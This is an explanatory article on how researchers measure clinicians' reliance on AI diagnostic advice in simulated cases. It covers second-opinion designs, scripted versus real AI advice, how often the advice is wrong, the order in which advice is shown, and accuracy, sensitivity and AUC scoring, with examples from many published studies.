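# Measuring how clinicians rely on AI advice in simulated diagnosis

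## What reliance on AI advice is, and why it is studied in simulations

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which a person's decision follows what an AI system recommends. In medicine, the person is usually a doctor or a nurse, and the advice may be a diagnosis, a probability of disease or a drug dose. The clinician normally makes the final decision, so the effect on the patient depends on both the quality of the advice and how the clinician uses it. Researchers study how clinicians use advice by giving them simulated cases with AI recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and recording their decisions. The methods come from engineering research on automation, the psychology of advice-taking and medical simulation.

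### One case from first answer to last

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment, run online in Germany in the summer of 2023. In it, 223 dermatologists each judged images of 24 skin lesions by moving a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant). After each first rating, a second scale appeared beside the slider with the AI's assessment, and the dermatologist could move the slider or leave it alone before giving a final answer. In the paper's example, the dermatologist's first rating is 70 and the AI's assessment is 83% malignant.

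This order of steps, in which the clinician answers, sees the advice, then answers again, is a second-opinion design. Researchers score both answers and the advice against a reference diagnosis, which they treat as correct. Küper and colleagues counted answers of 61 or higher as correct for a malignant lesion and 40 or lower as correct for a benign one.

With the slider at 70 and the advice at 83, the dermatologist and the AI agree. A case like this is little use for measuring reliance, because the dermatologist would probably have given the same diagnosis without the AI. In more than half of the study's decisions (2,847 of 5,352), the first answer, the advice and the final answer were all correct.

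Now suppose the slider starts at 30 and the advice is still 83. If the lesion is malignant, the advice is right, so a dermatologist who moves up to 75 corrects a mistake, while staying at 30 is under-reliance. If the lesion is benign, the advice is wrong, and moving up to 75 is over-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To observe both kinds of error, Küper and colleagues made the AI wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions. They told participants it was about 80% accurate but not which recommendations were wrong.

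Some researchers set a stricter standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use a definition by Schemmer and colleagues, who treat appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system has not shown that ability, however good the results. In the German experiment, the dermatologists were right about 64% of the time before the advice and 65% after it. If they had simply copied the AI, they would have scored 19 out of 24, or 79%, but would not have shown appropriate reliance under this definition.

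### Trust in machines and advice from people

Much of this vocabulary comes from engineers who study how people supervise automatic equipment. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in the journal *Human Factors*, begins with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had named these failures "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997. The corresponding terms in research on AI advice are over-reliance and under-reliance.

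Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour. They connect the two using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, so trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust the equipment but have no time to engage it, or may decide that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. In the German experiment, the dermatologists' answers to a trust questionnaire explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice. The relationship is real but too weak to be a good basis for predicting what any one dermatologist will do.

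For the same reason, a record of over-reliance does not show its cause. One possible cause is automation bias, a habit of deferring to machines. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have been deferring to the machine, but may also have been tired or guessing between two diagnoses that both looked plausible.

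The second-opinion design has a separate origin in psychology. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced what is now called the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that earlier experiments had mostly looked at people deciding alone or at groups of equals. Neither resembles a person who consults someone else and then decides. In the judge-advisor system, the "judge" forms an opinion, receives a recommendation from the "advisor", and gives a final judgment for which the judge alone is responsible. Researchers can then calculate how far the judge's opinion moved. In many of these experiments the advisor was only a series of computer-generated numbers, so putting an AI system in the role took little adjustment.

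One of the most robust findings from this research is that judges give advice too little weight relative to their own first opinion. They do so even when the advice is a statistical forecast better than their own and they receive feedback on the outcomes. The two main explanations are that people can see the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advisor's, and that they overrate their own judgment. Either could apply to a doctor using a diagnostic tool. A clinician who ignores good AI advice may therefore be treating it as people treat advice in general, with no particular aversion to machines. To show such an aversion, a researcher has to compare how clinicians respond to the same advice from an AI and from a human.

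Studies differ widely in how much clinicians discount AI advice. In the German experiment, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's advice, but not both, was right in 1,953 decisions. By the study's scoring, the dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 221 of them (11%). In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, an October 2026 study of ear images, clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of the 499 cases (79%) in which it differed from their own, and 379 of those 395 final diagnoses were correct. The tasks and AI systems differed too much to draw conclusions about dermatologists as a profession from this gap. But the results are a reason not to assume that a high acceptance rate is a fault or that a low one is healthy scepticism.

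### Why researchers use simulated cases

In an ordinary clinic, it is often hard to tell whether the AI's advice was right. The true diagnosis may become known weeks later or never, and whether it does can depend on the decision under study. For example, a dermatologist who judges a lesion benign may never send it for biopsy. In a simulation, researchers set the reference diagnosis before participants see the case.

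Researchers can detect over-reliance only when the advice is wrong, and good systems are rarely wrong. If an AI erred in 2% of cases, a clinician who worked through 24 cases would see an average of about 0.5 wrong recommendations. Collecting enough errors on a real ward would take a long time, and researchers could not ethically leave a known error in the advice given to a doctor treating a patient. Lamé and Dixon-Woods (2020) argue more generally, in *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*, that simulation lets researchers reproduce rare and dangerous events as often as they like, under varying conditions, without putting patients at risk.

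Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart, a vital-signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, and two of the six were unsafe. The doctors were asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe doses were extreme, which could have inflated the 83%.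 The 29% is easier to overlook, but it is also a problem because that advice was acceptable.

Simulation also lets many clinicians diagnose the same case. On a ward, doctors see different patients, so one doctor may do better than another because their patients were easier to diagnose. With shared cases, researchers can compare doctors fairly, and can compare diagnoses of the same case with and without AI advice.

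The second comparison is important for over-reliance. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with computer-generated patients, based on 40 difficult written cases. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it still produced suggestions, but the doctor could not see them. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it an estimated 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 39% if it was hidden. Much of the apparent over-reliance may therefore be doctors making the same mistake on their own. The advice may account for the remaining 17 percentage points, although the study was too small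 to rule out chance.

### Attitudes, actions and performance

Researchers can record what clinicians think of the AI (attitudes), what they do with its recommendations (actions) and how good their decisions are (performance). In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and recorded which of these three each study had measured.

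| What the study measured | Studies (of 45) | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 33 | Accuracy (26 studies) |
| Attitudes | 20 | Trust (11 studies) |
| Actions | 18 | Agreement with the AI (8 studies) |
| All three | 5 | |

Researchers ran 26 of the studies as surveys, 17 as laboratory simulations, and only 2 in real clinics. The review included only studies in which clinicians used an AI aid, so the surveys were mostly sets of cases that participants worked through in a questionnaire, as the German dermatologists did.

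The counts describe a selected part of the field. Jackson and colleagues wanted findings that would hold across people, so they required at least 30 clinicians per study and excluded 222 studies at the full-text stage for having too few. This rule excludes experiments in which a few specialists read many images. Their search ended on 1 May 2025, and only 3 of the 45 studies used large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

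Most of these studies can show whether clinicians did better with the AI, but far fewer can show why. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to the chatbot GPT-4 diagnosed no better than doctors without it, even though GPT-4 alone outperformed them. Accuracy scores alone cannot explain a null result like this. A later trial of GPT-4 on patient-care tasks found a modest improvement.

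An invented example shows the difficulty. Take 100 cases in which clinicians working alone are right 70 times and the AI is right 80 times. Suppose the AI has the right answer in 20 of the clinicians' 30 errors and the wrong one in 10 of their 70 successes. One group of clinicians ignores the advice entirely and finishes on 70. A second group accepts the right advice in 10 of the 20 cases where it would help and the wrong advice in all 10 cases where it does harm, and so also finishes on 70. A study that measured only performance would report the same result for both: no benefit. Yet the first group needs a reason to listen to the AI, and the second needs help spotting its mistakes. A campaign to raise trust might help the first group, but the second already accepts every piece of harmful advice. (Clinicians who copied the AI every time would score 80, and clinicians who always knew which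 answer to keep would score 90.)

Records of actions would separate the two groups but would not explain the first group's behavior. Its members might distrust the AI, or they might think well of it but be too busy to read its recommendations. Researchers have to ask about attitudes to find out which.

Attitudes alone can also mislead. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short written cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. The participants trusted these about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors, but still accepted them 374 times out of 748. The trust ratings alone could therefore make the clinicians seem safer from bad advice than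 they were. They also rejected correct recommendations 112 times out of 680, including 26 cases in which time ran out before they answered. The clinicians didn't give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so nobody can tell how many of the 374 acceptances were changes of mind and how many were mistakes they would have made anyway.

So far, few studies could expose such a gap. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found that 57 had measured trust. Of those, 41 used clinicians' own reports and 17 used behaviour such as overriding the AI, which Lee and See would call reliance. Six compared trust with whether the AI was right.

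## Build the simulation: cases, advice and the order of steps

Even in a well-designed study, researchers learn nothing about reliance from most cases, so they should work out in advance how many cases they need.

### The form of the simulation

Researchers can present a case as an image, a written vignette, a conversation with a virtual patient or a staffed scene in a mock ward. *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support* (Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, 2024) advises copying only the essentials of the real decision, as long as participants have the information and tools they would expect at work. For a chest X-ray, this means telling them why the patient came in and letting them zoom and adjust the image. It also means asking them for the decision they would make at work, since radiologists report what an image shows, while general physicians use it to diagnose and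 treat the patient.

Image sets let each clinician read the most cases. In one experiment in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), 12 Italian radiologists each read 240 knee MRI scans. Written vignettes take longer. In *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with an assistant built on GPT-4. They spent 10 to 12 minutes on each case on average and finished between three and four. Their answers showed much more of their reasoning, because each one included several possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, a final choice and the next steps.

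A vignette also gives the doctor the history, examination and test results, so it cannot show whether the doctor would have asked the right questions. Everett and colleagues add that the format may make language models look better than they are, because their training text includes such vignettes. With a virtual patient, as in the Spanish primary care study, the doctor has to gather the clinical information. Wrong advice can then do harm that a vignette would not show, because a doctor who sees it early may never ask the question that would have exposed the error.

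Staffed simulations, like the mock intensive care ward with six patients per doctor, add colleagues, equipment and time pressure. They are expensive, and participants know they are being watched. *Human-AI teaming*, which observed teams working with a real AI agent in a simulated hospital, chose participants whose training had accustomed them to observation and filmed them with unobtrusive cameras. It acknowledges that being watched may still have had some effect. For estimating how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice, images or short vignettes are usually better because they supply enough cases. Richer simulations suit questions about how advice affects a consultation or a team. There is less evidence from these, and Strong and colleagues found that research so far has concentrated on interpreting diagnostic material.

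### Computer models of clinicians

Some papers with "simulation" in the title involve no clinicians. The researchers write a program that stands in for the clinician and run it thousands of times. These in silico models can help with planning, but they are not evidence of how clinicians behave.

Hofmann (2026), in *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, created 27 artificial decision-makers. Each had fixed probabilities of being right at first, of sticking with that answer, and of adopting the AI's answer when the two disagreed. Those with high competence and low certainty gained the most from AI. Such an agent's first answer is right 90% of the time, but it then reverses that answer 70% of the time. On a question with two options, it ends up right in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of cases, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so almost any AI would help it. We can therefore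 learn little from this result about real doctors who are skilled but unsure.

In *SimClinician* (2025), Cenacchi, Cao and Richards simulated 480,000 decisions by "synthetic psychologists", using data from 276 clinical interviews. They report that adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's assessment by 23%. But their program turns an override into an acceptance whenever the override's probability falls below a set threshold, which represents the extra effort of overriding. This rule accounts for some increase in acceptance.

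A model based on human data can still be weak evidence about clinicians if the data come from other people doing a different task. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) estimated that an AI must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when novice nurses use it for complex tasks. The data came from laypeople recruited online to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima based the effects of nursing experience and task complexity on theory, and describes the thresholds as illustrative. Such models are more useful for testing analysis code, or for estimating how many participants a study needs under different assumptions.

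### Cases and the reference diagnosis

Researchers cannot infer reliance when the clinician's first answer matches the advice, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Easy cases produce many such matches, which is a good reason to choose hard ones.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The researchers deliberately included more of the images on which experts had disagreed. This makes the reference answers less certain, because they came from those same experts. Between 10 and 13 radiologists had read each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them reported it. Their agreement was only 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

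With a reference like this, some advice labelled wrong may be right, and a participant who seems to over-rely on it may have read the image correctly. Fogliato and colleagues therefore repeated part of their analysis on findings where they expected experts to disagree least. If a biopsy result or a later confirmed diagnosis exists, it would be a firmer reference. If not, researchers can keep hard cases but drop those on which the experts were nearly evenly split.

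The mix of cases also matters, because a study with few positive findings can measure false alarms better than missed disease. In the dog X-rays, only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time, compared with 90% to 91% for the radiologists with the AI's help.

Open-ended answers require a different kind of reference. Everett and colleagues had two physicians grade each response on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from, or whether a doctor or the AI had written it. The graders agreed closely, but only the final diagnosis had a fixed correct answer, and a score of 14 out of 19 is neither right nor wrong. To compute reliance from such answers, researchers must decide beforehand what counts as right, for instance full marks for the final diagnosis.

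Finally, the answers should be new to both the clinicians and the AI. If a case is on the internet, a language model may have been trained on it and would then look more accurate than it would on a new patient. Everett and colleagues used unpublished cases based on real patients, and excluded a doctor who had seen them in an earlier study.

### A real AI system or scripted advice

Advice from a real system includes the mistakes that system makes, and a hospital deciding whether to buy it needs to know about them. In the dog X-ray study, radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars used a model that the company was considering for deployment. Only 52% of the findings it flagged were present, according to the reference. A researcher writing fictional advice might have hesitated to make so many flags wrong.

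Chatbots add complications. The assistant in Everett and colleagues' trial sometimes gave different diagnoses to different doctors for the same vignette. In 10% of the cases in which the doctor answered first, it failed to display the intended comparison of the two opinions. A more serious problem arose because doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but some of its "second opinions" probably repeated the doctor's. In a sample of 29 such cases, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, against 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers.

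Researchers can avoid both problems by running the AI on every case beforehand, saving its output and showing all participants the same text. The AI still makes the errors itself, but the doctor's first answer cannot influence them. This method rules out free conversation with the AI, so it suits studies of advice better than studies of dialogue.

Researchers can instead write the advice themselves and present it as an AI's, a method called Wizard of Oz. Lyell and colleagues used it with 34 medical students and nine chest X-ray scenarios. They wrote one correct and one incorrect set of findings for each X-ray. Each student saw three cases with correct advice, three with incorrect advice and three with none, allocated at random. Different students could therefore see the same X-ray with correct, incorrect or no advice, so wrong advice did not always come with the hardest images. A real system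 normally gives one answer per image, so researchers cannot vary its advice in this way.

Scripted errors have to be believable. Clinicians may spot an extreme recommendation, like the unsafe doses in the intensive care study, but miss a subtler one. The kind of error also limits what a study can show. In the medical student study, the wrong advice always pointed to plausible findings that were not there, so the results cannot show what students would do if the AI overlooked a real one.

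Real systems also tend to repeat their mistakes. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 laypeople to distinguish between colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of two AI models, one of which was trained on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed model made it harder for participants to match their reliance to the quality of the advice. Whether clinicians would have the same difficulty is unknown, and a simulation with randomly placed errors could not test it.

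Wizard of Oz studies deceive participants, who need to be told so afterwards, as the medical students were. The deception can also extend to the explanations given for a diagnosis. In Cabitza and colleagues' second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). A cardiologist wrote the explanations that supposedly came from the AI, and 40% of them were incorrect or not fully relevant by design.

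### How much of the advice should be wrong

Suppose a study has 30 cases. The AI is right on 80% of them, and clinicians working alone are right on 70%. The AI therefore makes 6 errors and the average clinician makes 9. If the errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on a case that the clinician gets wrong, the cases divide as follows:

- Clinician wrong, AI right: 30 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2 cases, which can reveal under-reliance.
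- Clinician right, AI wrong: 30 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 4.2 cases, which can reveal over-reliance.
- Both right: 30 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 16.8 cases.
- Both wrong: 30 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.8 cases.

Only 11.4 of the 30 cases can be used to measure whether the clinician chose well between a right answer and a wrong one. It is also optimistic to assume that the clinician and the AI make errors independently, since a blurred image or an unusual illness can mislead both. If both are wrong on *x* cases, 9 − *x* cases remain for measuring under-reliance and 6 − *x* for measuring over-reliance.

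| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Can reveal under-reliance | Can reveal over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.14 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.76 (the maximum here) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The second row matches the German dermatology experiment. Dermatologists were right 64% of the time and the AI 79% of the time, so if their errors were independent, exactly one of them would have been right in about 42% of decisions. The actual figure was 36%, which implies a correlation of about 0.14 between their errors. The correlation may differ in other tasks. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that combining human expertise with AI models gave the most accurate open-ended diagnoses, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.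 Combining them would help little if they always failed on the same cases. A small pilot in which clinicians answer the cases without advice will show how much the errors overlap in a particular set.

The overlap affects the measurement of over-reliance most because fewer cases can reveal it to begin with. At a correlation of 0.5, about one clinician in five would have no case in which a right first answer met wrong advice, so the study could not measure that person's over-reliance. Recruiting more clinicians improves the estimate of the average but doesn't add to the variety of AI errors. If errors were independent, forty clinicians would supply 168 chances to observe over-reliance, but all 168 would come from the same six wrong recommendations, so one unusually persuasive mistake could dominate the result.

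If time allows, adding cases is a safer way to get more tests of over-reliance than making the AI wrong more often. If the AI's errors are independent of the clinicians' and both are 70% accurate, the study gives 6.3 cases that test over-reliance and 6.3 that test under-reliance. Lowering the AI's accuracy to 50% changes these to 10.5 and 4.5. But participants may notice that the AI is poor and stop listening to it, and the study would then no longer describe how they would treat a good one.

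The position of the errors can also affect how participants see the AI. Cabitza and colleagues made the advice correct on the first five of their 20 ECGs to avoid putting readers off at the start. Since the AI was right on 70% overall, it must have been right on only 9 of the remaining 15 (60%), so readers formed their first impression when the AI was more accurate than it was later.

The accuracy that researchers claim for the AI also affects how often participants agree with it. Tajima draws on an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which 1,994 laypeople used a model that was right 80% of the time during the experiment, but read different claims about its accuracy. The claim alone raised their agreement with the model modestly, from about 75% when the stated accuracy was 60% to about 82% when it was 95%.

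Clinical studies differ in what they tell participants about the AI's accuracy. The German dermatologists read an accuracy figure that was true of the cases they saw. Lyell and colleagues told students that the AI had occasionally been wrong and that they should always double-check it. Such a warning is responsible, but it probably makes people more careful than they would be in ordinary work. If a system is 95% accurate in practice but only 80% accurate on a deliberately difficult case set, neither figure is a perfect one to give, because the first misleads participants about the cases and the second understates how well the system performs in practice. Researchers should at least report the exact wording they used.

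### When the clinician sees the advice

The second-opinion design is popular because it records each clinician's answer before showing the AI's advice, which lets researchers measure more than they can with other orders of steps. They can compute relative AI reliance (how often clinicians who were wrong at first switch to the AI's right answer) and relative self-reliance (how often clinicians who were right at first keep their answer against wrong advice).

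| When the advice appears | What researchers can measure | What they need for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| After a first answer | Changes of mind, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance, weight of advice | A second look at the case without advice |
| With the case, before any answer | Agreement with the AI, accuracy with right and with wrong advice | Unaided answers to the same cases |
| During a consultation | The same, plus changes in the questions the clinician asks | Consultations with the advice hidden |

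Comparing a participant's first and second answers shows the effect of the advice only if nothing else changes between them. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students gave a provisional diagnosis after reading the vignette, then saw the X-ray and the AI's findings together. A student who changed the diagnosis might have been responding to either. The control cases, which had an X-ray but no advice, made it possible to measure the AI's effect.

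Researchers can sometimes find evidence of reliance without asking clinicians to answer before they see the advice. In the dog X-ray study, the AI displayed a confidence level for every finding, and a red flag if the level reached 60%. Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just below 60% with those just above it, where the AI's confidence was almost the same. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered first reported 25% and 40%. The flag itself seems to have influenced both groups, especially the radiologists who saw the advice from the start.

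One drawback of the second-opinion design seems to be that asking for a first answer changes how people use the advice. The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions, equal to 5% of those that differed from the AI's. On the findings with the most reliable reference, they were right slightly less often than the other group when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more often when it was wrong (66% against 62%). Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups. With 11 radiologists in one group and 8 in the other, the study could not have detected a small difference.

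Cabitza and colleagues found a clearer advantage for showing the advice first, though the details complicate it.

| Accuracy with AI (less expert / more expert readers) | Own answer first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, advice only | 84% / 85% | 81% / 85% |
| Knee MRI, advice with heat map | 73% / 80% | 83% / 86% |
| ECG, advice only | 63% / 68% | 83% / 82% |
| ECG, advice with written explanation | 67% / 69% | 82% / 82% |

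In the knee experiment, the overall difference favoured showing the AI's advice first. This advantage came from the cases with heat maps, which highlighted the parts of the scan most important to the AI's diagnosis. Radiologists did worse when the heat maps appeared after they had answered. With advice alone, the order made no difference to the more expert readers, and the less expert ones did slightly better when they answered first, so the overall result reflects the combination of order and explanations.

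The ECG difference is much larger. Novices working alone were right 45% of the time and the AI was right 70% of the time, but novices who saw the AI's answer first reached 83%. Even if they accepted every correct recommendation, they would have had to diagnose 43% of the wrongly advised cases correctly, which is about as well as novices did without AI. Wrong advice would then have done them almost no harm, which is possible but better than clinicians manage in most studies. Different readers took part in the two orders, and those who saw the AI first never gave an unaided answer, so nobody can check whether they were simply better at reading ECGs. The finding needs a replication with a separate test of unaided skill.

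The trial of the GPT-4 assistant found a smaller gap in the same direction. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Everett and colleagues call the study exploratory, and the AI's echoing of doctors' answers may have weakened its advice to the doctor-first group.

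Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care also supports showing clinicians the advice early. According to Qian's summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than in a "sequential hand-off". Qian gives no effect size and does not define the hand-off, which may include arrangements in which the first party cannot revise its answer. This is therefore weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two orders.

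The studies suggest that clinicians follow advice more readily when they see it before making their own diagnosis. With an accurate AI, this can improve their performance, but it also leads to more errors when the AI is wrong. The proposed explanations are plausible but untested. Cabitza and colleagues suspect that doctors become attached to their first diagnosis, while Fogliato and colleagues point to the mental effort of reconsidering a finished case.

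Second-opinion results may understate how often clinicians would follow a product that displays its advice immediately. Researchers evaluating such a product should also include a group that sees the advice immediately, on the same cases. They can then use the second-opinion group to see who changed their minds and the other group to measure how well people perform with the product as sold.

### Comparison groups and randomisation

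Every study needs unaided answers to the same cases. A second-opinion design can use the answers participants give before seeing the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues did this, and their doctors scored 75% on these first answers. This comparison has two weaknesses. People sometimes correct themselves on a second look, even without advice. First answers may also not stay independent of the AI for long, since Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of their tool could influence what participants answered before seeing the next piece of advice. A separate group that never sees the AI, but also gets a second look, addresses both problems.

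Researchers must then decide whether each clinician works under one condition or several. In the knee MRI experiment, every radiologist read 60 scans in each of the four combinations of order and explanation, so differences in skill between radiologists could not distort the comparison. However, experience in one condition can affect behaviour in the next. For example, a clinician who has just noticed the AI make a bad mistake may still be wary of it when the condition changes. Giving each clinician only one condition prevents this but requires many more people, because one habitual sceptic in a group of 8 radiologists can noticeably shift the average.

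If clinicians read the same case twice, with and without AI, researchers usually leave a gap of some weeks, called a washout period, so that they forget the case. Their opinions about the AI may outlast this gap, so half of the participants should start with the AI and half without it. Lyell and colleagues avoided the need for a gap by never showing a student the same case twice, though each case still appeared with and without advice across the whole group.

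A study can randomise clinicians to conditions, or randomise conditions across the cases each clinician sees. Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors, which was convenient because a facilitator had to demonstrate the procedure, but it left 43 doctors in one group and 27 in the other. Doctors in the same session also share a demonstration and any misunderstanding it causes, so the analysis should allow for differences between sessions as well as between doctors. Six doctors, all in the group that answered first, did not follow the instructions on every case, for example by pasting in the vignette without their own answers. Software that reveals the advice only after saving the doctor's first answer would have prevented that mistake.

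The last choice is whether to tell participants the correct answer after each case. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines 74 studies of people working with AI and concludes that most paid too little attention to human learning. Without feedback, participants have little chance to discover where the AI is weak, so a study may underestimate what an experienced user could achieve. But with immediate feedback, they may learn faster than they would in a clinic. One compromise is to give feedback during practice cases and withhold it during the scored cases.

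## Score performance: clinician alone, AI alone and the two together

How researchers score the clinicians' answers can determine whether the AI appears to help.

### Choosing a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference diagnosis. It works well when clinicians name a disease, or when a set contains similar numbers of diseased and healthy cases. When few cases in the set are diseased, accuracy depends almost entirely on the healthy ones. Researchers then need to report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that clinicians identify, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they identify as healthy.

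*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a large Swedish trial of breast screening with and without AI support. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Fewer than 1 woman in 100 had cancer, so accuracy would have been about 98% in both groups, too similar to show the improvement.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which keeps healthy cases from dominating the score. Someone who marked every finding absent in the dog X-rays would have had an accuracy of 93% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports balanced accuracy for 76 dermatologists, who averaged 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% when it came with explanations. But only 34 improved with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same, so the spread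 is worth reporting as well as the average.

If clinicians give a rating instead of a yes-or-no answer, researchers can also calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off between healthy and diseased. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

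Suppose a clinician rates two malignant lesions 80 and 40, and two benign ones 45 and 10. The malignant lesion has the higher rating in three of the four possible malignant-benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With a cut-off of 50, the clinician catches one of the two cancers and clears both benign lesions, so accuracy is 75%. If AI advice raises all four ratings by 15 points, their order doesn't change and the AUC is still 0.75. The clinician now catches both cancers but raises one false alarm, so accuracy is also still 75%. Sensitivity, however, has risen from 50% to 100%, and specificity has fallen from 100% to 50%. Most patients would care about that change, which AUC and accuracy don't show.

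Whether clinicians or AI perform better can depend on the score used. In a 2026 study of skin cancer diagnosis, an AI model had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for physicians, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. But expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. They were also best at naming the exact disease, with an accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 72.2% for the best AI model, according to the abstract on cancer.fr.

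For open-ended diagnosis, clinicians often list several possibilities. Top-1 accuracy counts a case as correct only if the reference diagnosis is first on the list, while top-3 accuracy counts it if the diagnosis is among the first three. Accuracy can be much lower when the diagnosis must come first than when it only has to appear on the list. In a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues, a language model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 published cases but put it first in only 52%, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

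Top-3 accuracy suits the early stage of an investigation, when the list of possible diagnoses determines which tests to order. But AI can raise it without changing a doctor's leading diagnosis, because the doctor can add the AI's suggestion in third place. Researchers should report both top-1 and top-3 accuracy.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) developed a 19-point rubric that Everett and colleagues later reused. It gives 15 points for three possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, two for the final diagnosis, and two for the next steps. A doctor could get the final diagnosis wrong and still score 17 out of 19, or 89%, so an average score of 76% does not mean that 76% of the diagnoses were right.

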